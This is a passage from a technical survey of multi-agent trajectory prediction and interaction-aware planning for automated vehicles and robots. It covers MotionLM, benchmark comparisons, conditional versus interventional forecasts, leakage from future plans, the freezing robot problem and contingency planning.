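The vocabulary starts from a grid of forward and sideways displacements, relative to the agent's heading when the forecast begins. Each coordinate runs from −18 to 18 metres, enough for speeds up to 36 metres per second, and has 128 bins about 0.28 metres wide. Vehicles change speed little in half a second, so each token records the change from the previous displacement. This takes only 13 values per coordinate, or 13 × 13 = 169 tokens, compared with 16,384 for every pair of bins.

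For a driver travelling at 8 metres per second, the token (0, 0) repeats the last 4-metre step. The token (−1, 0) shortens the next step by 0.28 metres, which means braking at about 1.1 metres per second squared. If the 13 values are symmetric around zero, the strongest possible braking is six times that, about 6.8 metres per second squared.

An encoder first summarises the map, the traffic lights and the agents' recent motion. A transformer decoder then produces 16 tokens per agent, covering eight seconds. Let $a_t^n$ be agent $n$'s token at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ all agents' tokens before that step. The model factorises the joint forecast as

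$$p(A_1,\ldots,A_T \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p\left(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, C\right).$$

The first product runs over time, and each step depends on everything all the agents did earlier. The second product treats the agents as independent within a step. The decoder's attention mask enforces this by hiding all tokens of the current and later steps. The same structure allows forecasts in which one agent follows a fixed plan.

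Training maximises the probability of each recorded token given the recorded tokens before it. In use, the model predicts from its own earlier outputs instead, so errors can build up. The researchers suspect that coarse tokens limit this buildup by making the model's input less precise.

At each step, the sampler keeps each agent's most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 percent, then draws one of these for each agent. It feeds the draws back into the decoder before the next step. In one run, or *rollout*, it might draw two braking tokens for the human driver in the merge, which makes the pedestrian more likely to step out. In another, the driver accelerates and the pedestrian stays at the kerb. *MotionLM* has no built-in list of manoeuvres, so its different modes come entirely from repeated sampling.

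The competition version draws 512 rollouts from each of eight separately trained copies of the model. K-means clustering groups them into six joint modes. Two rollouts belong together only if every agent's path is close in both, so rollouts where the driver yields and the pedestrian waits stay separate from those where the driver yields and the pedestrian crosses. Each cluster's share of the rollouts is its estimated probability.

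### When agents are not independent within half a second

The researchers justify treating agents as independent within a step by citing human reaction time. Drivers generally need at least half a second to release the accelerator after a vehicle ahead brakes. Until then, each driver is acting on earlier events, and any response appears in the next step.

This can briefly produce the conflict from the opening example. If A and B are each as likely to accelerate as to brake, both accelerate in a given step with probability 0.25. From the next step on, each car's forecast depends on the other car's acceleration, so one car can back off. Human drivers sometimes do the same when they reach a merge with neither ahead.

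The assumption is weaker when two agents respond at the same moment to something outside the model's inputs. A siren can make two drivers brake within the same half second, and the encoded scene may not include the siren. Two people walking arm in arm also move together without one reacting to the other. Automated cars may react in less than half a second or coordinate by radio. Shorter time steps would help with fast reactions but not with hidden common causes, and they would make the sequences longer.

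### How much the joint part contributes

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* benchmark asks for joint forecasts of two interacting agents. A forecast counts as a miss if no single scene puts both agents close enough to where they went. The *MotionLM* researchers compared these test results in 2023:

| Method | How it forms scenes | minADE (m) | Miss rate | Joint mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | Scene-level mixture | 0.98 | 0.494 | 0.119 |
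| M2I | Influencer and reactor | 1.35 | 0.554 | 0.124 |
| MTR | Multiplies separate forecasts | 0.92 | 0.441 | 0.204 |
| JFP | Pairwise scoring | 0.88 | 0.423 | 0.205 |
| *MotionLM* | Motion tokens | 0.89 | 0.412 | 0.218 |

*MotionLM*'s joint mAP was 1.3 percentage points higher than JFP's, a relative gain of 6 percent, but its minADE was slightly worse. MTR nearly matched JFP by multiplying the probabilities it predicted for each agent separately, and it easily beat two methods designed for joint prediction. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend at least as much on predicting each agent's path accurately as on pairing the paths correctly.

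The model's ablations support the same conclusion. Joint mAP on the validation data was 0.201 when the two agents' forecasts could influence each other only at the start, and 0.215 with an exchange every half second, a gain of about 7 percent. Combining eight copies of the model helped more, since a single copy averaged only 0.169. Regular exchanges had a larger effect on the overlap rate, which they cut by 28 percent. As with the social attention in *VISTA*, modelling interaction reduces impossible scenes more than it reduces average error.

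### Joint forecasts built from separate ones

The results for MTR suggest starting with strong single-agent forecasts and adding a small joint stage. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its network first forecasts each relevant agent separately, then keeps the internal vector behind each mode and adds the agent's position in a shared coordinate system. Attention then exchanges information across agents and across each agent's modes, and a final layer turns the updated vectors into a set of joint scenes. Unlike pairwise scoring, this can change the trajectories themselves, so if A's merge requires B to brake, B's predicted path can change to include the braking.

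SHARP also works with agents that have only just come into view, such as a car that emerges from behind a lorry at the merge and may have been visible for no more than a second. It processes observations in short windows, such as one second, and carries a summary forward. In a single-agent test with one second of history, minFDE fell from 2.55 to 1.48 metres when the network was trained both with and without that summary.

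On the Argoverse 2 multi-agent test, SHARP's minFDE was 1.15 metres, compared with 1.24 for DeMo, the best earlier method that also carries information forward. Its Brier-minFDE was 1.80, compared with DeMo's 1.93. Brier-minFDE adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to its most accurate scene. SHARP's average penalty is therefore 0.65, only slightly below the 0.69 it would get by giving all six scenes equal probability. The model's six scenes are fairly accurate, but its probabilities are little help in predicting which one will happen.

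*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) uses *scene-level* in a narrower sense. Its network, DSiGAT, takes three seconds of data on up to six motorway vehicles. For each vehicle, it predicts the probabilities of keeping its lane, moving left and moving right, and a path for the next four seconds. Training penalises predictions that place vehicles less than two metres apart. On recordings from the I-80 motorway in California, 8.7 percent of its predicted scenes placed vehicles closer than that, compared with 10.9 percent for the best competing method.

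DSiGAT outputs one scene instead of several possible ones. It predicts a path for each of the three manoeuvres and averages them, weighted by probability, so it has the averaging problem described earlier and can place an undecided driver on the lane marking. The two-metre limit is also lenient because it applies to single points. Cars are more than four metres long, so one can overlap the back of another without violating the limit.

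### The current leading entries

Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge and still led the results that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge this year, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards remain open.

The winning model, Parallel ModeSeq, predicts six joint scenes at once and uses attention to share information between the agents in each scene. The scenes are ordered, and each depends on those before it. The usual training method corrects only the forecast closest to what actually happened, which often leaves several near-copies of the same outcome. Parallel ModeSeq instead corrects the first scene that is close enough and lowers the confidence of all the others, including later ones that also match. This makes later scenes more likely to cover different outcomes.

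Zhou and colleagues report a minADE of 0.77 metres and a miss rate of 0.378 for a single model with 11.2 million parameters. The runner-up, *IMPACT* (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025), had a minADE of 0.97 metres and a miss rate of 0.432. Two years earlier, *MotionLM* had a minADE of 0.89 metres and a miss rate of 0.412, using eight copies of its model. The mAP scores from the two years are not directly comparable, because in 2024 Waymo changed how it groups manoeuvres for that measure.

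Even the leading model's forecasts are often wrong. In 38 percent of cases, none of its six predicted scenes placed both agents close enough to their real positions. In cases with a cyclist, the figure was 49 percent. In 19 percent of all cases, at least one of the two agents in the model's most confident scene overlapped with the other or with another road user. Waymo's overlap measure includes every road user visible at the start, while the model forecasts only two agents jointly. The two predicted paths can therefore avoid each other and still overlap with a third road user.

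*IMR* (Wang, Pan and Liu, 2026) reports first place in Argoverse 2's multi-agent ranking with a Brier-minFDE of 1.59, ahead of the previous leader, QCNeXt (2023), at 1.65. QCNeXt still has the lower minFDE, at 1.02 metres against 1.08, so IMR's advantage comes from better probabilities. IMR combines 60 scenes from ten trained models, whereas SHARP scores 1.80 with one model.

### Computing time and rare outcomes

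More rollouts improve *MotionLM*'s forecasts but take longer. For one copy of the model and two agents, the researchers measured:

| Rollouts | Time (ms) | Miss rate | Joint mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 0.556 | 0.146 |
| 64 | 44 | 0.511 | 0.159 |
| 256 | 138 | 0.497 | 0.166 |

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly two metres in 138 milliseconds. Eight copies need eight times the computation, and one suggested remedy is to train a faster model to imitate the large one. Predictors that output all their scenes at once avoid the sampling loop. SHARP takes about 30 milliseconds per scenario, Parallel ModeSeq takes about 48, and DSiGAT takes 168 for six vehicles. These tests used different hardware and numbers of agents. According to the IMR paper, the computation required by the model's decoder limits real-time use.

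Rare joint outcomes are harder to capture by adding computing time. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in any of 512 rollouts. If it appears once or twice, grouping the rollouts into six modes will probably merge it into a more common one or drop it. Discarding the least likely tokens at every step can also rule out an unusual action, such as sudden hard braking, no matter how many rollouts the sampler draws.

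The benchmarks give developers little reason to fix this, because a model scores higher for predicting a second version of a common outcome than for correctly predicting a rare one. Penalties for overlap add to the problem because, while they remove thousands of impossible collisions, they also train the model never to predict that two cars both go. In the opening example, that outcome has only a 2 percent chance, but it is the one a planner most needs to guard against.

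### Does the pairing change what a planner does?

Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested this on 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes. Each scene-level forecast paired several futures of the ego car with futures of the surrounding traffic. Wang compared it with a version that combined every learned ego future with every learned traffic future and weighted each pair by the product of their probabilities. This removed only the link between the ego car and the traffic, leaving the individual forecasts for all road users and the relationships among the other road users unchanged.

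The planner compared up to 40 candidate trajectories. For each one, it gave more weight to scenes in which the predicted ego path was similar. Removing the link changed 3.0 percent of the planner's choices when similarity was defined broadly and 8.1 percent when it was defined narrowly. With the narrow definition, the estimated costs changed for 88 percent of routes, but usually not enough to change which candidate was best.

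Wang found no clear difference between the versions with and without the link in how well the chosen trajectories fared against the recorded traffic, though the average slightly favoured the version without it. Mixing the futures also spread the probabilities more evenly across scenes, which may have made the planner more cautious, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of losing the pairing. The recorded road users could not respond to the planner's choices, so the test could count a forecast as a mistake even if it correctly predicted that a driver would yield.

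## Predicting how others will respond to the robot's own plan

A joint forecast for the merge pairs each future of the human driver with a future of the ego car. But the ego car chooses its own future, so its planner needs separate predictions of what the driver will do if the ego car pulls ahead and if it holds back. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya and colleagues write this query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

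A forecast that ignores the ego car's plan averages over everything the ego car might do. Suppose another driver would yield with probability 0.8 if the ego car pulled ahead and 0.1 if it held back. If the model gives both plans equal weight, it predicts 0.45, which is wrong for both.

### Fixing the robot's choices in a joint forecast

Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019), in *PRECOG*, built a joint model that moves all agents forward one short step at a time. The position of agent $a$ at step $t$ is

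$$S_t^a = \mu^a(S_{1:t-1}, \phi) + \sigma^a(S_{1:t-1}, \phi)\, Z_t^a,$$

where $\phi$ holds the agents' past positions and a lidar scan, a neural network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $Z_t^a$ is a random number (one per coordinate). Other agents' positions enter only from the previous step, so agents react to one another with a delay of one step. The random number stands for the agent's decision, since different values give different reactions to the same situation.

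To answer a what-if query, the model fixes the robot's numbers and draws everyone else's at random. Any change in the robot's path then affects the others' next steps. The robot's path can still vary because the robot also reacts to the others, so fixing its numbers is more like fixing a driving style than a list of positions.

*PRECOG* searches for the numbers that take the robot to a goal $\mathcal{G}$ by maximising

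$$\mathbb{E}_{Z^h}\left[\log q(S \mid \phi) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid S, \phi)\right],$$

averaged over the human drivers' random numbers $Z^h$. The first term measures how normal the whole scene looks compared with recorded driving, and the second how close the robot gets to its goal. A planner could score the robot's path alone, but Rhinehart and colleagues warn that this might put other people in unusual and precarious situations.

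In testing, the method received the position that the recording car actually reached. On nuScenes scenes with two cars, this reduced the squared error for the other car by 29 percent. With five cars, the error for the nearest neighbour fell by only 2 percent. No robot carried out the plans, so the test measures how much knowing one car's destination improves predictions of recorded traffic.

### Giving the predictor the whole plan

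Step-by-step sampling is slow, and its errors accumulate. Tolstaya and colleagues instead trained a network that takes the ego agent's complete future trajectory as an input and forecasts the other agents' motion in a single pass. They call this method *conditional behavior prediction*. During training, the network received one vehicle's recorded future in 95 percent of examples and no future in the rest, so it learned to produce both conditional and marginal forecasts.

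Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, knowing one vehicle's future reduced the probability-weighted error in predicting the other by 10 percent, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. The minADE, which ignores probabilities, fell by only 3 percent, so knowing the plan seems to help mainly by showing which of the already predicted modes is likely.

Robots that work near people can use the same kind of query. *CARE* (2026) describes an earlier method, InteRACT, that forecasts a person's intent from the robot's planned actions, and warns that the forecast must match the command the robot finally executes. If a safety filter slows the robot after the forecast, the planner has predicted the person's response to a motion the robot doesn't make.

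### Measuring how much two agents affect each other

The interactivity score mentioned earlier compares forecasts with and without another agent's future. Let $s^A$ be one possible future of agent A, and $S^B$ the uncertain future of agent B. The effect of $s^A$ on the forecast for B is the KL divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(S^B \mid s^A)\,\|\,p(S^B)\right] = \sum_{s^B} p(s^B \mid s^A)\,\log\frac{p(s^B \mid s^A)}{p(s^B)}.$$

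The score averages this divergence over A's possible futures:

$$I(S^A, S^B) = \sum_{s^A} p(s^A)\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(S^B \mid s^A)\,\|\,p(S^B)\right].$$

In the invented table for the merge, the pedestrian crosses with probability 0.56 overall, 0.92 if the driver yields and 0.025 if the driver goes first. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are 0.31 if the driver yields and 0.70 if the driver goes first. The driver yields with probability 0.60, so the score is 0.60 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.47. For two agents with two futures each, the score ranges from zero, when the agents are independent, to 0.69.

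Interactions are rare in recorded driving, so researchers use the score to find them. It can also help a car decide which road users need a detailed forecast. Tolstaya and colleagues tested predictions of the ego car's path that used only some of the other cars in each scene. Keeping the highest-scoring cars worked better than keeping the nearest ones when they kept up to four, but keeping the nearest worked better when they kept more.

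Swapping the two agents doesn't change the score, so it can't show which one is influencing the other, or whether either is. The researchers' measures picked out one pair of cars that were slowing down in parallel lanes because a traffic light had changed.

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts with the ego car present and absent. The model learns to make the forecast for the absent case from simulated traffic without an ego car. The system uses the difference between the two forecasts to weight prediction errors, so that training concentrates on the road users whom the ego car affects most.

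Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, generalise these measures. For a scene $\xi$, the *surprise potential* is

$$S(\xi) = \mathcal{D}\left(\mathcal{F}(\xi),\, \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{G}(\xi))\right),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ now stands for a function that edits one vehicle's motion, $\mathcal{F}$ forecasts the agents' trajectories, and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the forecast changes. Five people each judged 1,000 pairs of nuScenes scenes, choosing the more interactive one, and a model trained on their choices ranked the whole validation set. Out of eight ways of preparing the scene, the best was to replace the vehicle's past motion with short segments from other recordings. This gave a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking, while simple rules such as distance to the nearest road user stayed below 0.3. Scenes with high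 scores also brought two test planners closer to collisions, which makes the score useful for choosing test cases.

Editing the past generally worked better than editing the future. Ding and colleagues suspect that a predictor trained with another agent's future as input suffers from information leakage and handles unusual futures badly.

### Observing a bold plan and carrying one out

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, object that conditional forecasts do not estimate how the robot's plan would affect others. In recorded traffic, a driver who merges boldly has usually seen that the other driver is making room. A model trained on these recordings learns that bold merges and yielding go together. When a planner considers a bold merge, the model therefore predicts that the other driver will yield, even if that driver has shown no sign of it.

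The difference is visible in the two distributions. Let $h$ be the human driver's future, $r$ the robot's, and $\hat r$ the plan. If the context $C$ leaves out nothing that affects both cars, the conditional forecast is

$$p(h \mid r = \hat r, C) \;\propto\; \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, C)\; p(\hat r_t \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, C).$$

The interventional forecast uses the *do-operator*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside:

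$$p(h \mid do(r = \hat r), C) \;=\; \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, C).$$

The first formula, which gives the conditional forecast, has an extra factor, the probability that a human in the robot's place would have taken each step of the plan. For a bold plan, this probability is high when the other driver yields and low otherwise, so the factor shifts the forecast towards yielding. An intervention removes the factor because the robot follows the plan whatever the other driver does. Tang and colleagues describe the conditional forecast as the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

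They demonstrated the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths meet. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation in acceleration, and the car that would arrive sooner at its current speed has right of way. At the start the human has right of way, because the human's car is 1.9 seconds away and the robot's is 3 seconds away. The robot then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second.

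The human has little time to brake. If the human holds a steady speed, right of way passes to the robot after 0.75 seconds, when the human is 9 metres from the meeting point. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 3.6 metres per second squared, more than twice the rate the driver model treats as comfortable. If the human doesn't brake at all, the robot reaches the meeting point after 1.75 seconds, when the human's car is one metre short of it.

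To compute the conditional forecast, Tang and colleagues weighted simulated futures by how likely a human driver in the robot's place would be to follow its plan. A driver is most likely to accelerate hard when the other car has already slowed, so those futures received the most weight. In the forecast, the human in the other car always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carried out the plan in repeated trials, the human sometimes went first, and some trials ended in collisions. When the human did yield, they started braking much later than forecast.

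The plan in this example is deliberately aggressive. For a gentler plan, such as holding a steady speed on an empty approach, the extra factor may be nearly the same whatever the human does, in which case the two forecasts agree. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that, in general, conditioning on an action equals intervening only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what is already in the shared history. Merges seldom meet this condition, because drivers time them by watching each other.

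### A test for information from the future

The interventional distribution isn't known for real roads, so Tang and colleagues looked for a symptom they could detect in recorded data. Another driver's motion over the next two seconds can't depend on what the ego car will do after that. If the later part of the ego car's plan improves the forecast for those two seconds, the model is using information the driver would not have.

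They split six seconds of the ego car's future into three parts and calculated the Shapley value of each, the same measure that Makansi and colleagues had applied to neighbours. The table gives the average contribution to reducing the error over the first two seconds, for *Trajectron++* on nuScenes:

| Part of the plan | Original network (m) | With the leak blocked (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
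| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, 39 percent of the plan's contribution came from events that had not yet happened. This information leaked through a recurrent network that compressed the whole plan into one vector and used it to help choose the type of manoeuvre. Blocking that input removed the effect. The average contributions are tiny, about half a centimetre each for the later parts of the plan, but they vary widely between scenes. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to show only in the small share of scenes with strong interaction.

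The leak can improve ordinary accuracy scores. Compared with a network that received no plan, the leaking version improved the likelihood score by 13 percent and the corrected version by only 5 percent, while the two versions had the same minADE. Tang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks first exclude models with large Shapley values for later parts of the plan, and then compare the accuracy of the remaining models.

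Benchmarks have been slow to include the ego agent's plan. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that they typically test forecasts made without one. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes the plan from the ego agent's recorded future in both training and testing, though at test time it keeps only one position per second to imitate a rough intention. These positions can still reveal how others responded, since a recorded bold merge suggests that the other driver probably made room.

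### Rolling out the plan one step at a time

*MotionLM* can avoid this leak because it generates motion in half-second steps. To test a plan, it fixes the ego agent's motion tokens and samples the other agents' tokens, each of which depends only on earlier ones. This *temporally causal* rollout has the same form as the interventional formula above. *PRECOG* is also temporally causal because of its one-step delay.

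*MotionLM* compares this causal rollout with a version that exposes the query agent's whole future at once. Soft mAP, a variant of mean average precision, rose from 0.395 without any plan to 0.410 with the causal rollout and 0.427 with the full future. The paper attributes much of the extra gain to forecasts that make no sense as reactions. For example, an automated car is waiting behind another car and is evaluating a plan to drive forward into the space the other car occupies. In recordings, a waiting car moves forward when the one ahead has left, so a model given the whole plan predicts that the car ahead will leave. If the automated car then carried out the plan, it would hit the other car from behind.

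Planners that compare several plans also need *causally consistent* forecasts. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) defines forecasts as causally consistent if two ego plans that are identical up to some moment always produce identical forecasts up to that moment. Suppose the ego car creeps forward for one second in both plans, then stops in one and goes in the other. If the forecasts for that first second differ, the planner is assuming that others will react to a decision the ego car has not yet shown. Encoding each plan as a whole can cause this error, and so can random sampling, unless the plans share the same random seeds.

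*Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) points out that decoders automatically preserve time order when they receive the plan one step at a time. *INTERACT* (2026) uses this property to turn SMART, an existing step-by-step traffic model, into a predictor that responds to the ego car's plan, without retraining SMART.

### Causes that the recordings leave out

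Correct time order doesn't help with a cause that is missing from the data. Suppose 30 percent of drivers on the main road flash their headlights to let a merging car in, and the tracking system does not record headlights. Merging drivers pull out 90 percent of the time after a flash and 10 percent of the time without one. Drivers who flash always yield, and the others yield to a car that pulls out 20 percent of the time.

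With these invented numbers, the main-road driver yields in 84 percent of the recorded cases in which a car pulled out. If the ego car pulled out without regard to the headlights, only 44 percent would yield. A temporally causal rollout still predicts 84 percent, because the pulling out comes first and the yielding second. Writing $u$ for the hidden signal, each step of the rollout uses

$$p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, C) = \sum_u p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, u, C)\; p(u \mid h_{<t}, \hat r_{<t}, C).$$

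The last factor depends on the ego car's own earlier steps, so the model treats the ego car pulling out as evidence that the other driver flashed, even though the planner forced the move. *MotionLM* acknowledges this limit and states that its method removes only the false correlations that come from breaking time order.

Two proposed safeguards reject plans unlike anything in the data. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how probable a plan is before trusting the forecast for it, and Tang and colleagues suggest a separate detector for unfamiliar plans. Neither would catch the headlight problem, because pulling out is common in the recordings.

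### Newer tests with forced and invented plans

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested how learned traffic models perform when they don't control one of the cars. Three models simulated Waymo scenes, first controlling the ego car along with the other traffic, then with the ego car forced to follow its recorded path. In one scene, the ego car stopped at a yellow light, but the simulated car behind didn't react and ran into it.

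Schofield and colleagues counted a model as confused when forcing the ego car to follow a given path lowered a standard realism score by more than 0.05. This happened in 17 percent of scenes for TrafficBots, 36 percent for GUMP and 0.6 percent for SMART. GUMP was confused more often than TrafficBots even though its overall realism score was higher, so that score is a poor guide to how well a model handles a car it doesn't control. The researchers attribute the failures to training in which the model controls every agent and can therefore make all their futures compatible. SMART is instead trained on recorded histories. Retraining TrafficBots with a random 10 percent of agents following their recordings reduced its confusion rate from 17 to 7 percent.

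SMART's result is encouraging for systems such as *INTERACT* that build on it, but the test always forced the ego car onto the path it had actually driven. The test did not include other plans, which have no recorded response to compare with.

The same difficulty arises in *driving world models*, which are video models that generate future camera images from a chosen ego action. *CausalDrive* (2026) forced aggressive cut-ins and counted how often the simulated neighbours slowed down. They did so 12.5 percent of the time in Vista, an earlier model, and 82 percent of the time in CausalDrive when it was prompted to make neighbours polite. The benchmark counts slowing down as the correct response, but some real drivers don't yield. A planner trained among neighbours who nearly always yield could learn the overconfidence that Tang and colleagues warned about.

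*ReactDrive* (2026) applied five invented manoeuvres to each of 100 scenes per dataset and asked people to compare the resulting videos. They preferred the neighbours' reactions in its videos to those in other models' videos, and fewer of its frames appeared to show a collision. These results show that the reactions look plausible, but they don't measure how often real drivers would have reacted that way.

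Investigating an accident requires a third kind of forecast, a *counterfactual*, which estimates what would have happened in one particular episode, given everything observed in it. An interventional forecast covers only what drivers would generally do in such a situation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that came out of a side street as the ego car approached an intersection. If the ego car had accelerated instead, the other car would still have come out, but a model given only the earlier history and the new action may omit it. Two world models failed this kind of test in a simulator that could rerun the same episode with a different ego action. The simulated road users followed fixed paths, so the test covered only the first second or so, before people have time to respond.

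For longer responses, Rahmani and colleagues call for controlled deployments in which automated cars deliberately test how people react. In the headlight example, a car that chose at random when to pull out would break the link between its moves and the hidden signal, so its records would show the true yielding rate of 44 percent. But it would also pull out in front of drivers who did not intend to yield, so an experiment on public roads could use only small variations that are safe even if nobody yields.

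## Planning a motion when others may react to it

An interventional forecast predicts how a human driver would probably respond to each possible plan. The planner still has to choose a motion while the driver's actual response is uncertain. Most planners treat this choice as an optimisation problem. They differ mainly in whether they treat other people's motion as fixed or as something the plan can change.

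### Minimising a cost over the next few seconds

Bouzidi and colleagues write the planning problem as

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k(z_k,u_k) + J_N(z_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1} = f(z_k,u_k), \quad z_k \in \mathcal{Z}, \quad u_k \in \mathcal{U}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the ego agent's state at step $k$, such as its position, heading and speed, and $z_0$ is its current state. The control $u_k$ is its action at that step, such as accelerating or steering, and $f$ approximates the vehicle's physics. The cost $J_k$ penalises slow progress and jerky motion along the way, and $J_N$ penalises a bad final state. The sets $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the states and controls allowed by limits such as traffic rules and braking strength.

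Predictions usually enter through $\mathcal{Z}$. If $p_k$ is the ego agent's position and $\hat{y}_{j,k}$ the predicted position of agent $j$, the planner can require

$$\lVert p_k - \hat{y}_{j,k} \rVert \ge d$$

at every step. Other planners put distance into the cost. The controller in a study by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, adds a penalty for entering someone's personal space to the penalty for being far from the goal. A constraint rules out touching the predicted path, while a penalty lets the planner trade closeness for progress. The cost can also include terms for courtesy.

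The ego agent carries out only the beginning of its plan, then measures the scene and solves the planning problem again, often ten times a second. Engineers call this *model predictive control*, or MPC. Frequent replanning makes up for many bad forecasts, but it can't help once the ego agent no longer has enough distance to brake.

### The freezing robot problem

Suppose a robot enters a corridor four metres wide as a person walks towards it. The robot predicts that the person will keep their current velocity, but its estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres per second. Four seconds ahead, the standard deviation of the person's sideways position is one metre, so the region that contains them with 95 percent probability is about four metres wide. A planner that must avoid this region finds no path, although the person is only half a metre wide.

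Trautman and Krause (2010) call this failure the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres.

Better forecasts would seem to be the remedy, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect ones would not be enough. Let $Y_R$ be the robot's trajectory and $Y_1,\ldots,Y_n$ those of $n$ people. The planner minimises the expected cost

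$$J(Y_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(Y_R, Y_1, \ldots, Y_n)\right],$$

where $c$ combines path length with penalties for collisions. If the planner knows everyone's path exactly, the expectation disappears and $J$ is simply the cost of threading through $n$ fixed paths. Each extra person adds a path to avoid while the room stays the same size, so the lowest achievable cost keeps rising. Uncertainty spreads each person over more of the floor and raises it further.

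This calculation is flawed because it fixes people's paths before the robot moves. Even an exact forecast of three people walking shoulder to shoulder down an empty corridor shows no gap for the robot. But in recordings of pedestrians, such groups open a gap when someone comes the other way. One robot that did not account for this drove into a cafeteria wall while trying to get out of people's way.

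To let the robot count on cooperation, Trautman treats it as one more member of the crowd, with a joint distribution over all the paths in which people and robot both help to avoid collisions. Trautman also considers predicting people's motion given the robot's path and assuming that everyone gives way to it, but this would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot. The joint model, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a distribution over smooth paths for each person and then couples these distributions to represent cooperation. The robot follows its own part of the most probable joint outcome. If someone keeps coming without making room, the measurements gradually outweigh the assumption that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

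The test consisted of 488 runs at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, a version of the model that also inferred people's goals did about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive method was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, which gave the robot a better view than its own sensors would have.

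### Keeping two plans open

Freezing also happens on the road. In the merge, suppose the ego car is 32 metres from the merge point and travelling at 8 metres per second, like the human driver. This time the driver either brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared to make room or holds speed. The planner assigns a probability of 0.60 to yielding.

Suppose another driver will either yield to the ego car or hold speed, and yielding is more likely. If both cars hold their speed, they will collide, so a single trajectory that is safe in both cases has to let the other car through. But if the other driver yields, both cars slow down and wait for each other. A planner that considers only the more likely case will drive on, and its prediction will be wrong four times in ten.

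*Contingency planning* prepares a separate plan for each future but makes the plans identical at the start. With two branches, the problem becomes

$$\min \; \sum_{m=1}^{2} p_m \sum_k J(z_k^m, u_k^m) \quad \text{with} \quad u_k^1 = u_k^2 \;\text{ for } k < K_s.$$

Branch $m$ must keep clear of the driver in future $m$, which has probability $p_m$. The branches share their first $K_s$ steps, so those steps must be safe in both futures. Solving this problem repeatedly, as in MPC, is called *branch model predictive control*.

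In the merge, let the shared part last one second, during which the ego car holds its speed and covers 8 metres. By then a yielding driver has slowed to 6.5 metres per second, which a tracker can detect, and the branches separate:

| | Driver has slowed | Driver is still at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car's plan from then on | Hold 8 m/s | Brake at 2 m/s² |
| Ego car after four seconds | At the merge point | 9 m short of it |
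| Other car after four seconds | 12 m short of it | At the merge point |

If letting the other car through takes three seconds, the cautious single plan always adds a three-second delay, while the tree adds it only when the driver doesn't yield, for an average delay of 1.2 seconds.

A longer shared part gives the other driver more time to show a choice, but it leaves the ego car less room to stop. If the shared part lasts one second, the ego car must then brake at 1.3 metres per second squared to stop before the merge point. The required braking rises to 2 metres per second squared after two seconds and 4 after three.

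A tree with one branch for every combination of futures would soon become too large. The branch planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested finds the driving corridors the ego car can reach and gives each corridor a branch. One branch can then cover several predicted modes that require the same response.

### Responding to others and influencing them

In the tree above, the ego car discovers the driver's choice, but the driver may be waiting to see what the ego car does. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) calls a planner *passively contingent* if it prepares for different choices but assumes its own motion won't affect them. An *actively contingent* planner also models its influence on those choices.

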